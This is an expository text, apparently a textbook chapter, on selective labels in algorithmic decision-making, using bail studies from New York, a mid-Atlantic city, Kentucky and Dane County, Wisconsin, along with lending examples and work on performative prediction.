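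Contraction can only test release rates up to 90%, because an analyst can remove people from the lenient judge's list but can't add any. A city couldn't use it to find out what would happen if it released 95% of defendants.

The 12 failures also result from a combined policy, in which the lenient judge jails ten people and the model picks ten more. Suppose the model worked alone, and its 20 riskiest defendants included only five of the judge's ten. It would then jail 15 of the 90 people the judge released, and release five whose outcomes are unknown because the judge jailed them. If eight of those 15 had failed to appear, the model's total would be between 10 and 15 failures, depending on those five. Even 15 would be no worse than the stricter judge's total, but the range would be wider if the model and the lenient judge agreed less.

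A gap of three failures between two judges with 100 cases each means little, because identical judges would often differ by that much by chance. With 10,000 cases each, the same rates would give a gap of 300, far more than chance could explain. A lenient judge seldom hears that many cases, so a study may need to pool judges of similar leniency.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and develops the idea more formally by treating the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. It also uses the differences between judges to train a model, whereas contraction only evaluates a model that is already trained.

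### Whom New York's stricter judges jailed

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law requires judges at bail hearings to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, so the main outcome was failure to appear. The researchers trained a model on facts available to the judges, such as the current charge and past record, and sorted the judges into five groups by leniency.

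New York's second most lenient group of judges jailed more defendants than the most lenient group. It could have made all of these additional detentions among the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from there, and the rest were of people with lower predicted risk. If the judges had agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the additional detentions would have been of the riskiest people whom the most lenient group released.

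The next table shows the cost, compared with the most lenient group of judges.

| | Extra people jailed per 100 defendants | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same fall in failures | 6.3 | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, with the same number jailed | 13.0 | 32.9% |

These figures come from cases assigned almost at random, with known outcomes. The most lenient judges released every additional defendant the model would jail, so the court recorded whether each one came back. Even if the model's predictions are imperfect, the failures to return that it would have prevented did happen.

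One finding doesn't depend on the comparison between judges. The model predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants had a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, so if the judges knew something extra about these defendants, it didn't help much.

### The simulation, which needs more

The study's best-known result is that ranking defendants by predicted risk could cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Both figures come from a simulation and depend on a stronger assumption than the results in the table do.

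Following the model while keeping the release rate the same would mean jailing some defendants whom judges released and releasing some whom judges jailed. The court has outcomes for the first group but not the second. For the second group, Kleinberg and colleagues used the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded features. This assumes that the jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like those similar defendants. Reweighting in credit scoring relies on the same assumption about rejected applicants.

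Suppose that the model jails ten people whom the judge released, six of whom had failed to appear, and frees ten whom the judge had jailed. The recorded features of the ten it frees suggest that only one would fail to appear, so the simulation shows five fewer failures under the model. But if the judge had jailed those ten because of something that came up in the hearing, and four would actually have failed to appear, the reduction is only two, less than half the reported figure.

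Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this risk and report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen. They also cite the evidence from judge assignment as a sign that the bias is small. That evidence makes some gain from better ranking very plausible, though it doesn't establish the figure of 24.7%. A real court would probably gain less anyway, because judges would use the predictions as advice and ignore some of them.

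The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded features alone, without whatever else the judges had noticed in court. If those extra impressions were useful, the judges should have done better than this model. They did much worse, which suggests that on average the unrecorded impressions were noise.

Judges might have other goals, such as avoiding racial disparities or violent crime, and an algorithm that ignored those goals could look better than it is. In the simulations, a suitably designed ranking reduced failures, the jail population and racial disparities at once, and violent crime also fell. A similar pattern appeared among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties across the country, where most judges also had to consider the risk of a new crime.

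### From the most lenient judge to everyone

Contraction works only up to the most lenient judge's release rate. Extrapolating beyond that rate requires estimating how the failure rate changes from strict to lenient judges and assuming that the trend continues until everyone is released.

In the invented courthouse, 18.75% of released defendants fail to appear when a judge releases 80 of 100, and 20% when a more lenient judge releases 90. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, it would be 21.25% with all 100 released, or about 21 failures. Without that assumption, the lenient judge's records only narrow the total to between 18 failures, if all ten jailed defendants would have returned, and 28, if none would have.

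The line could be wrong, because a very lenient judge may jail only people who are almost certain to flee. If nine of the ten would have missed court, the true total is 27, and the failure rate rises sharply in the only range without data. Data from more judges would show whether the trend is linear up to a 90% release rate, but not beyond it. The method is therefore safer in a court where some judges release nearly everyone than at a lender whose most generous officer approves 40% of applicants.

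In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) use the near-random assignment of New York's bail judges to correct the algorithm itself. A model trained only on released defendants learns how often released people of each kind fail to appear. Suppose that, among defendants who have missed court before, one judge releases half and 20% of those released fail to appear, while another releases 70% and 24% fail to appear. Extending that trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives 30%. An ordinary model would learn a rate between 20% and 24%, and a corrected one would learn 30%.

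Their main concern is discrimination, which they define by comparing people with the same potential outcome. For example, if the police make more arrests in one group's neighbourhoods, that group's defendants will tend to have longer records. An algorithm that uses past arrests will then tend to score a defendant from that group as riskier than one from another group, even if both would return to court. The remedy is to measure such gaps in the inputs and remove them.

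Measuring a gap among people who would return to court requires information about jailed defendants as well as released ones. An audit of released people alone can miss the gap, as in the lending audit, where the measured gap was always zero. Differences between judges let an analyst estimate averages for a whole group, though not what any particular detainee would have done. Arnold and colleagues report that their algorithms eliminated this discrimination and also predicted more accurately. Any estimate of accuracy for all defendants must also depend partly on the extrapolation, since nobody can observe what the jailed ones would have done.

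### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many courts already give judges a risk score and let them override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges improve on the score when they override it. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt such a tool. Judges there often overrode it, for both high-risk and low-risk defendants. The study measured misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

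A judge may overrule a score because she wants to release more people, or because she thinks she can predict this person's behavior better than the score does. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who differs only in preferring to release 85% of defendants instead of 75% will then match the algorithm, and she will beat it only if she is better at predicting who will misbehave.

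If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, an algorithm releasing the same share would choose the 80 with the lowest risk scores. In this example, the judge jailed 12 of those 80 and released 12 people with higher scores instead. To estimate the algorithm's result, the researchers need to know how the 12 jailed low scorers would have behaved if released. Other judges released more of the same kinds of people, so the researchers look only at low scorers, measure how misconduct changes from strict to lenient judges, and extend that trend to the point where all low scorers are released. They repeat this at many score cutoffs so that every judge has a matching comparison, and they allow for sampling error when counting the judges on each side of the comparison.

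| Result | Judges |
|---|---|
| Did worse than the algorithm when overruling it | 90% |
| Made overrides no better than random choices | nearly 70% |
| Did better than the algorithm | 10% |

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. Angelova and colleagues report the same split of 90% and 10% in the version they published in 2025.

As in the earlier study of hiring managers, whose exceptions to a test led to recruits who left sooner, this study examined decisions that departed from a prediction, but it could say more about the exceptions that worked. The best judges beat a model of their own decisions, which suggests that they used real information missing from the records. The others did worse than models of themselves, as New York's judges did on average. Information outside the records therefore mostly adds noise to most judges' decisions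 but improves those of a few. A single assumption about hidden confounders for a whole courthouse would miss this difference between judges.

The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race higher than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail.

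A court would struggle to pick out the skilled 10% of judges from their CVs. Their experience, politics and demographics were similar to those of the other judges, and the only notable difference was that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. To find them, the court would have to compare outcomes across many cases, because a judge with a short record might look skilled through luck.

Angelova and colleagues also review studies of overrides in medicine, and the results are mixed. In one study, measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more. Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions became no more accurate on average unless they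 also had information about the patient's context.

### When the roster isn't enough

All of the comparisons between judges assume that cases are assigned nearly at random. In New York, a defendant's judge depended on who was working when the case came up. Among cases from the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, Kleinberg and colleagues found no apparent link between a judge's leniency and the defendant's recorded features. This supports the assumption, but the same check can't be done for unrecorded features. If a lenient judge always worked the shift that handled minor arrests, her good results would partly reflect lower-risk defendants.

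Even when cases are assigned at random, judges may differ in the conditions they set for release as well as in whom they release, and those conditions could change how the same person behaves. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the better judges more often required treatment or counselling, and the weaker ones more often set money bail. Some of the difference in misconduct may therefore come from the conditions, and a model that copied only the choice of whom to release would not reproduce that part.

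Differences in skill cause a further problem. The simple reading of the two invented caseloads assumed that the stricter judge would jail everyone the lenient judge jails, plus ten more. Economists call this condition monotonicity. Suppose instead that the stricter judge would free four of the lenient judge's ten detainees and jail 14 people whom the lenient judge would free. The difference of three failures then reflects both groups. If three of the four would have missed court, six of the 14 must have been people who would also have missed it, because the lenient judge's 18 failures, minus six and plus three, equal the stricter judge's 15. The correct figure would then be six failures among 14 people, rather than the three among ten given by the simple reading.

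The city's judges had quite different misconduct rates at the same release rate, so their skill varies and strict monotonicity looks doubtful there. Angelova and colleagues' method does not require strict monotonicity, but it does assume that the trend across judges extends to the people nobody released. They extrapolated with both straight and more flexible lines, and in another version went only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest. The results were similar each time, and also when they changed the definition of misconduct or looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels.

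Contraction doesn't need monotonicity either, but the lenient judge's skill can still distort the results, because the model's detentions include that judge's. If the judge was unusually good at spotting people who would flee, the evaluation would credit the model with ten good decisions that the judge made. Kleinberg and colleagues examined this possibility and concluded that it did not explain their results.

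In another New York study, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This doesn't contradict the higher figure of 90% from the mid-Atlantic city, because Rambachan's estimate is a minimum and comes from a different place. A judge can also predict less accurately than an algorithm by being inconsistent, without repeating the same mistake.

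Natural experiments of this kind also leave some gaps in overlap. If a bank applies one scoring rule to every applicant, no officer is more lenient than another, so assigning files at random doesn't fill these gaps.

These studies also don't test what happens when outcomes take years. Bail cases usually end within months, so courts soon know who came back. The evidence from bail is therefore much more relevant to selective labels than to long delays. A bank could compare lenient and strict loan officers in the same way, but it would still have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default.

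### Why decision makers lean towards the hidden mistake

The gap in the records can also influence the decisions that create it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay $7,500 in bail. Nobody can prove that jailing him was a mistake, but if the judge had released him and he had then committed a crime, people would have known to blame the judge.

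Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, builds a model of judges who want to avoid blame. A judge can demand money for release or let the defendant go without paying. The expected costs to the judge are

money bail: (chance of detention) × (cost to the judge of a detention),

no money bail: (chance of misconduct) × (cost to the judge of visible misconduct).

If a defendant pays the bail and then misbehaves, the judge receives no criticism in this model, because the harsh choice looks right. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, a detention brings the judge 1 unit of criticism, and misconduct after a lenient decision brings 10. The judge then expects 0.5 units of criticism from setting money bail, and will set it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If someone else took half of the blame for misconduct, the threshold would rise to 10%,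 even if nobody's predictions changed.

Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky already had access to a risk label of low, moderate or high for each defendant. That month, a new law recommended no money bail for anyone with a low or moderate label and gave no recommendation for the rest. The formula behind the labels stayed the same. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them about risk, the new recommendation should have made no difference.

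Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from a base of 31%. Near the border between moderate and high risk, the share rose by 6.2 points from a base of 16%, or about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk label, which they had previously been free to ignore, so part of the change could have come from judges seeing labels they used to overlook. To check, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The change in label had nearly as much effect before the law as after, which implied judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% leaves an increase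 of 30–40% for cases near the upper border.

Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about these people from a label.

This is strong evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but weaker evidence about why. Shared blame could explain the change, and Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But Kentucky's judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have followed the recommendation because overruling it required them to give a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

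Whatever the motive, the recommendation probably gave the court more information. More people went home without paying bail, including some who would otherwise have stayed in jail, and the court could then see whether they returned to court. By contrast, a lender that blames its officers for every default but never for a lost customer should expect them to refuse more applicants, leaving it with fewer outcomes that could show the refusals were wrong.

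Albright's estimates concern what judges decided, and more lenient decisions are not necessarily more accurate. A court can test whether advice improves a judge's decisions by randomly choosing which cases include it, as one did in Dane County, Wisconsin.

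## A randomised trial of advice to a judge

At a person's first court appearance in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either demands cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a trial from mid-2017 to 2019, an algorithm calculated a risk assessment for each case, and the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases. The judge still made every decision, so the court could study the algorithm without letting it decide any cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with advice and the algorithm alone.

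### The advice and the decisions

The algorithm is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that courts in more than 25 states use. It uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. Imai (2025), in lecture slides also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, lists the scoring rules. A 21-year-old with another charge pending and no other record gets five points for the risk of a new crime, which is level 4 out of 6. The PSA also scores the risk of missing court and flags a high risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The judge may have information that the PSA doesn't use, such as a police officer's account of the arrest or what a defence lawyer says about the person's family and job.

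The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 943 without advice and 948 with it. The computer produced a recommendation in both arms of the trial, so the researchers could count how often the judge departed from it.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
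| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge agreed with the algorithm in 76% of cases when shown its advice, compared with 70% without it. The judge demanded cash bail in roughly 25% of cases either way, so the advice affected who got cash bail more than how many people did. The algorithm recommended cash bail more often, in 36% of cases.

The study measured three outcomes: 18% of people missed a court date, 25% had a new arrest and 5% had a new arrest for a violent crime. The rest of this section is mostly about new arrests. It uses "reoffend" to mean having a new arrest, although an arrest doesn't prove that the person committed a crime.

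These are interim data from around 40% of the cases in the trial. Imai gives the follow-up as two years for half of the sample. Shin, Jiang and Imai (2025), in the notes to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the software package that contains the data, say that the data cover only half of the planned follow-up period and are for illustrating methods, not for drawing conclusions about the PSA. A short follow-up misses later arrests in both arms, so it shouldn't favour either one.

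### Why the unknown outcomes cancel

A judge can make two kinds of mistake here. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then reoffends, which the court can count. The other is unnecessary bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the court cannot count those cases, so the judge's error rate is unknown in both arms, but researchers can still learn the difference between the two rates from the trial.

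For each arm, let

- a be the share of people who get a signature bond and reoffend,
- b be the share who get a signature bond and don't reoffend,
- u be the share who get cash bail but would not have reoffended on a signature bond.

The judge's error rate is a + u, and the records contain a and b but not u. Now let q be the share of all the people in an arm who would not reoffend on a signature bond. Each of them got either a signature bond or cash bail, so b + u = q, and therefore

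error rate = a + u = a + q − b.

Chance divided the cases between the arms, so q is the same in both apart from luck. With 1 for the arm with advice and 0 for the arm without it,

change in error rate = (a₁ + q − b₁) − (a₀ + q − b₀) = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀).

The unknown q has cancelled, and the court's records contain everything that is left.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each arm, and let U be the unknown number who get unnecessary bail when the judge decides alone.

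| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, reoffended | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, did not reoffend | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail, would not have reoffended | U | U − 20 |
| Cash bail, would have reoffended | 250 − U | 260 − U |
| Total mistakes | 150 + U | 120 + U |

With advice, 20 more people were released on a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. Since both arms contain equally many people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, 20 fewer must have received unnecessary bail. The advice prevented 30 mistakes per 1,000 people, whatever U is. The judge's own error rate could still be anywhere from 17% to 40%.

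The two mistakes need not count equally. If unnecessary bail is c times as bad as a signature bond for someone who reoffends, the change in total cost is

(a₁ − a₀) − c × (b₁ − b₀).

D'Amour shows that a court can calculate this from the share of people it releases and the share of all cases that end in release followed by a bad outcome. Earlier methods such as contraction already use both figures, so the court only has to add a value for c. D'Amour thinks it is useful to state that value openly, because different people suffer the two harms.

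### What the trial has to assume

Randomisation makes the two arms alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. Comparing them therefore doesn't require the assumption, needed in most off-policy evaluation, that the judge's decisions depend only on recorded facts. The comparison still depends on two other assumptions.

One assumption is that the advice affects a person's behaviour only through the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. This would fail if the judge told people their scores and knowing them changed their behaviour. It could also fail because judges in Dane County can order monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, which the analysis leaves out. If a high score led the judge to add monitoring to a signature bond, the same person might behave differently in the two arms despite getting the same recorded decision.

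The other assumption is that advice in one case doesn't affect the next. A judge who sees the PSA in half of the hearings might learn to estimate it in the other half, which would make the two arms more alike and hide part of the effect. The researchers kept only first arrests to make such spillover less likely, and they cite a check in their earlier work that found no sign of it.

The definition of a mistake is also narrow, because it depends only on what a person would do on a signature bond. Demanding cash bail counts as correct even when that person pays it, goes home and reoffends anyway. In a preprint with the same title as the published study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) contrast this definition with the approach in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). That approach separates people who would reoffend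 only if released from those who would reoffend whatever the judge decided. The distinction is more useful to a court but requires stronger assumptions.

### Little sign that the advice helped

Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the numbers behind the published charts. With advice, the share of people who got a signature bond and reoffended rose by 1.9 percentage points. The total share who got a signature bond fell by 0.4 points, so the share who got one and did not reoffend fell by 2.3 points. By the formula above, unnecessary bail rose by the same 2.3 points, and the total error rate rose by 4.2 points.

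The standard error is 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +11, and the increase could easily be due to chance. The results for missed court dates and violent crime were also not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the error rate as unchanged, but the interval is too wide to support that claim. The data make a large benefit unlikely, but they are compatible with a small benefit, no effect or some harm.

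The true effect is probably fairly small, because agreement with the algorithm rose by only 5.6 points. If the advice mainly moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18, and the error rate can't have moved by more than 5.6 points in either direction. If the interim data are 40% of the total and the other cases are similar, even the full trial would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, still too large to detect an effect of two or three points reliably.

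Because the advice might help in some cases and not in others, Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show it. They considered only rules whose use of advice either only increases or only decreases as the risk scores rise. For new arrests, the best rule showed judges the PSA only for people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. It lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing advice.

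This finding looks fragile. Shin's code measures the gain on the same cases used in the search, which tends to exaggerate it. The opposite kind of rule, which favours showing advice for people with low scores, lowered the error rate for new arrests by almost as much, 0.9 points. For missed court dates, the opposite kind lowered the error rate by 3.2 points and the original kind by only 0.1. The data therefore don't show that a court should reserve the PSA for extreme cases.

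### Bounds on an algorithm that never decided a case

The algorithm's recommendation was recorded for everyone in the trial, although no arm let the algorithm decide. In the arm without advice, the judge and the algorithm agreed about 659 people, so in each of those cases both were right or both were wrong. In another 195 cases, the judge gave a signature bond where the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the court knows which of those people reoffended.

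The remaining 89 people would have received a signature bond from the algorithm but got cash bail from the judge, so nobody knows whether they would have reoffended on a signature bond. The algorithm was wrong about each person who would have, and the judge was wrong about the rest. Depending on how many would have reoffended, the difference in mistakes can vary by up to 2 × 89 = 178. Dividing by the 943 cases gives an assumption-free range for the difference in error rates that is 18.9 percentage points wide.

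The arm with advice narrows the range, because the judge released a somewhat different set of people there. Suppose the algorithm would release 600 of every 1,000 people, and let R be the number of those 600 who would reoffend on a signature bond. Randomisation makes R the same in both arms, apart from chance.

| Among the 600 | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, reoffended | 50 | 90 |
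| Signature bond, did not reoffend | 460 | 450 |
| Cash bail, so outcome unknown | 90 | 60 |
| Possible values of R | 50 to 140 | 90 to 150 |

R must fit both columns, so it lies between 90 and 140. The lower limit is the 90 people who reoffended in the arm with advice, and the upper limit follows from the 460 in the other arm who did not reoffend. The range is 50 people wide, narrower than the range from either arm alone.

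The 50 reoffenders in one arm can't be added to the 90 in the other to narrow the range further. D'Amour explains that nobody sees the judge decide the same case both with and without advice, so we can't tell how far the two groups of released people overlap. Using the larger count for each outcome is the best anyone can do without more assumptions. It still gives a narrower range than contraction, which would use only the more lenient arm.

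Ben-Michael and colleagues apply this reasoning within groups of similar people, which narrows the range from 18.9 points to 12.0. The table shows how error rates would change if the PSA replaced the judge deciding without advice, before allowing for sampling error.

| Type of mistake | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Signature bond for someone who reoffends | −4.0 to +2.0 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | +6.7 to +12.7 |
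| All mistakes, counted equally | +2.7 to +14.7 |

Out of every 100 people, the algorithm would require cash bail from about 11 more than the judge did. In the best case for the algorithm, it would require bail from four more people who would have reoffended and about seven more who didn't need it. In the worst case, it would require bail from two fewer people who would have reoffended than the judge did, while imposing bail far more often overall.

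The increase in unnecessary bail is statistically clear, but the increase in total mistakes is less so. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the algorithm, it does worse than the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 0.6 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. After allowing for sampling error, the judge is reliably better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below 1.78, the data don't show which is better, and the algorithm was not reliably better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The preprint gives the corresponding thresholds as 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.

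Among non-white people, the algorithm's total error rate for new arrests was significantly higher than the judge's, but for white people and for women, the comparison was inconclusive at every cost ratio.

### Llama 3 in the judge's place

The same method can test any algorithm that produces a decision for each case on file. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, described the facts that the PSA uses, and asked for cash bail if the risks were "too high" and a signature bond if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high. Llama 3 chose unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, overall and in every subgroup. Its rate of signature bonds for people who reoffended was generally not significantly different from the judge's.

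This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The test used a single prompt that asked for the decision first and then the explanation, so the model could not reason in writing before it answered. Nobody had trained it on local outcomes or told it how common reoffending was, and "too high" left the cutoff up to the model. A current model with better instructions might well be less harsh.

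Even a more capable model can't use what the judge hears in court if it receives only the dozen facts in the prompt, and it might gain little from reasoning harder about so few facts. Anyone could test a new model without a new trial by running it on the same 1,891 cases and calculating the range. The data are public, so the tester would need to check that the model had not seen the outcomes in training.

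A new model's value as an adviser is harder to measure because the existing data don't include the judge's reaction to its advice. A court would have to run another trial to observe that reaction.

### Why New York pointed the other way

In the New York simulation, a model that ranked defendants by predicted risk cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. In Dane County, the algorithm would probably have made more mistakes than the judge. Both results could be right because the studies involved different tasks.

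The New York researchers set the model's jailing rate to match the judges'. Following the PSA's recommendations would have meant requiring cash bail from 36% of people, while the judge required it from 25%. An algorithm can be better than a judge at separating high-risk from low-risk people and still make more mistakes if its cutoff is too strict. In the next table, 250 of 1,000 hypothetical people would reoffend if released on a signature bond.

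| | Cash bail | Unnecessary bail | Signature bond, reoffended | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Algorithm, same number of bails | 250 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Same algorithm, stricter cutoff | 360 | 220 | 110 | 330 |

The error costs matter for the same reason. If someone has a probability p of reoffending, a signature bond has an expected cost of p and cash bail has an expected cost of c × (1 − p). Cash bail is the better choice only if

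p > c / (1 + c).

If a new crime and unnecessary bail are considered equally bad, that means a probability above 50%. Only about a quarter of the people in the trial reoffended, so this measure will count a lot of cash bail as a mistake, whoever orders it, and will penalise a harsh algorithm most. A court that considers a new crime three times as bad as unnecessary bail would set the cutoff at 25%. For that court, the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the PSA is better at preventing new arrests.

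The algorithms were also very different. The New York researchers trained a model on a large set of local cases that could learn how facts combine, while the PSA adds up a few points using the same rules in every county. The outcomes differed too, since the New York result concerns failures to appear and the Dane County figures above mainly concern new arrests.

The judges may also have differed. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. A trial in one county can't show whether its judges are typical, and Dane County's judges may be unusually good at using what they hear in court.

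The New York simulation may also have overstated the model's performance by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, which the Wisconsin analysis doesn't assume. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the New York comparison between lenient and strict judges also favoured the model without relying on that assumption.

The difference in cutoffs seems most likely to be the main cause, and the existing data could test this. Researchers could raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended cash bail for about 25% of people, the share for whom the judge required it, and then recalculate the range. If the score then did at least as well as the judge, its strictness was the problem. If it still did worse, they could try using the New York method to train a model on earlier Wisconsin cases. If that model did well, this would suggest that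 the PSA was too crude. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be the judges or their extra information. With 1,891 cases the answer might be unclear, so the full trial data would be valuable.

A court with many judges could learn how much the effect of advice depends on the judge by randomising advice within each judge's caseload and comparing the results across judges. None of these tests would show what the 89 people would have done on a signature bond. To learn how similar people would behave in future, a court would have to give some of them signature bonds, preferably at random.

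## Retraining on approved cases, and paying to learn about the rest

If a model also decides whose outcomes the institution will see, retraining on new outcomes corrects some of its early mistakes but leaves others in place permanently. For example, a court that never gives signature bonds to a certain group of people can't discover that it was too strict with them, however often it updates its algorithm.

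### Which mistakes retraining corrects

Suppose the invented lender, which breaks even at a default rate of 25%, starts receiving 100 applications a year from each of two new groups, C and D. Its model rates the riskier group as the safer one.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate the model predicts | 30% | 15% |
| True default rate | 15% | 30% |
| Lender's decision | Refuse all | Approve all |
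| Cost of the mistake per year | $40,000 in missed profit | $20,000 in losses |
| Model's estimate once the 2026 loans end in 2031 | 30% | 30% |

The lender finds out about group D because it made the loans. But by the time the 2026 loans have ended, it will have approved five years of applicants and can expect to lose $100,000 on those 500 loans. It could spot the mistake sooner from early defaults if it allowed for the age of the loans. It will never get such a warning about group C, where its mistake costs twice as much each year and doesn't appear in the accounts.

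False pessimism can also start with bad luck. Suppose 20% of a small group would default, which is low enough for lending to be profitable, and the lender makes five loans as a test. There is a 26% chance that two or more borrowers default. The recorded rate is then at least 40%, the model rejects everyone else in the group, and the lender makes no further loans that might have changed the estimate. A group that looks safer than it is keeps getting loans until enough defaults are recorded to correct the estimate. After many rounds, the remaining mistakes are therefore mostly unjustified refusals.

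Retraining on approved cases still helps. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds in which a lender scored invented applicants, saw the outcomes of those it accepted and retrained its model. The model improved as the data accumulated, but the share of bad loans among the applicants it would accept stayed about six percentage points higher, on average, than for a model also trained on the outcomes of refused applicants. The lender would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because a test on accepted loans put the share of bad loans at 1.4% when the true figure for new applicants was 21%.

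### How one retraining can go to the extreme

Models can also change the people they judge. Applicants might pay off a credit card to raise their scores, for example, or a refusal might push them into worse debt. Researchers call this performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining can still settle on a stable model, meaning one that is the best fit for the population it has itself produced. Each round shrinks the distance to that model by at least the factor

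η = εβ / γ,

as long as η is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, β measures how sensitive the training objective is to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the objective curves around its best point.

The theorem assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, drop that assumption and give a small example of what can go wrong. Each applicant has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It predicts that each applicant will repay with probability σ(θx), where σ is the same curve used in the model of raters in RLHF. The lender approves anyone for whom θx is at least 0.

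If the lender saw all outcomes, training would minimise

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)),

which is lowest at θ = 0. The model would give everyone a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender would approve them all. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender approves only people with x = 1. They all repay, so the training loss is just log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ rises. A single retraining therefore takes θ all the way to B. If B is 5, the model now gives approved applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and refused applicants a 0.7% chance. Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so the missing outcomes cause the whole error.

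The example deliberately uses a restrictive model. Because the model has no constant term, it can raise its prediction for one group only by lowering it for the other. Most real models are more flexible. The example shows how large the error can get, but not how often lenders make one like it.

### Assuming the worst about refused applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep refused applicants in the training data and be pessimistic about how well the model predicts them. For each one, the lender needs a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment, l and u. The method replaces the unknown loss with

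ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where ℓ₀ is the model's loss if the applicant defaults and Δ is the change in that loss if the applicant repays instead. This is a smooth stand-in for the larger of the two expected losses, one at l and one at u, and is never below it.

The limits come from similar applicants whom the lender approved. Suppose 80% of borrowers with a credit score of 60 repay, and the lender assumes that the chance of repayment changes by at most two percentage points for each point of score. The chance of repayment is between 70% and 90% for a refused applicant with a score of 55, and between 20% and 100% for one with a score of 30.

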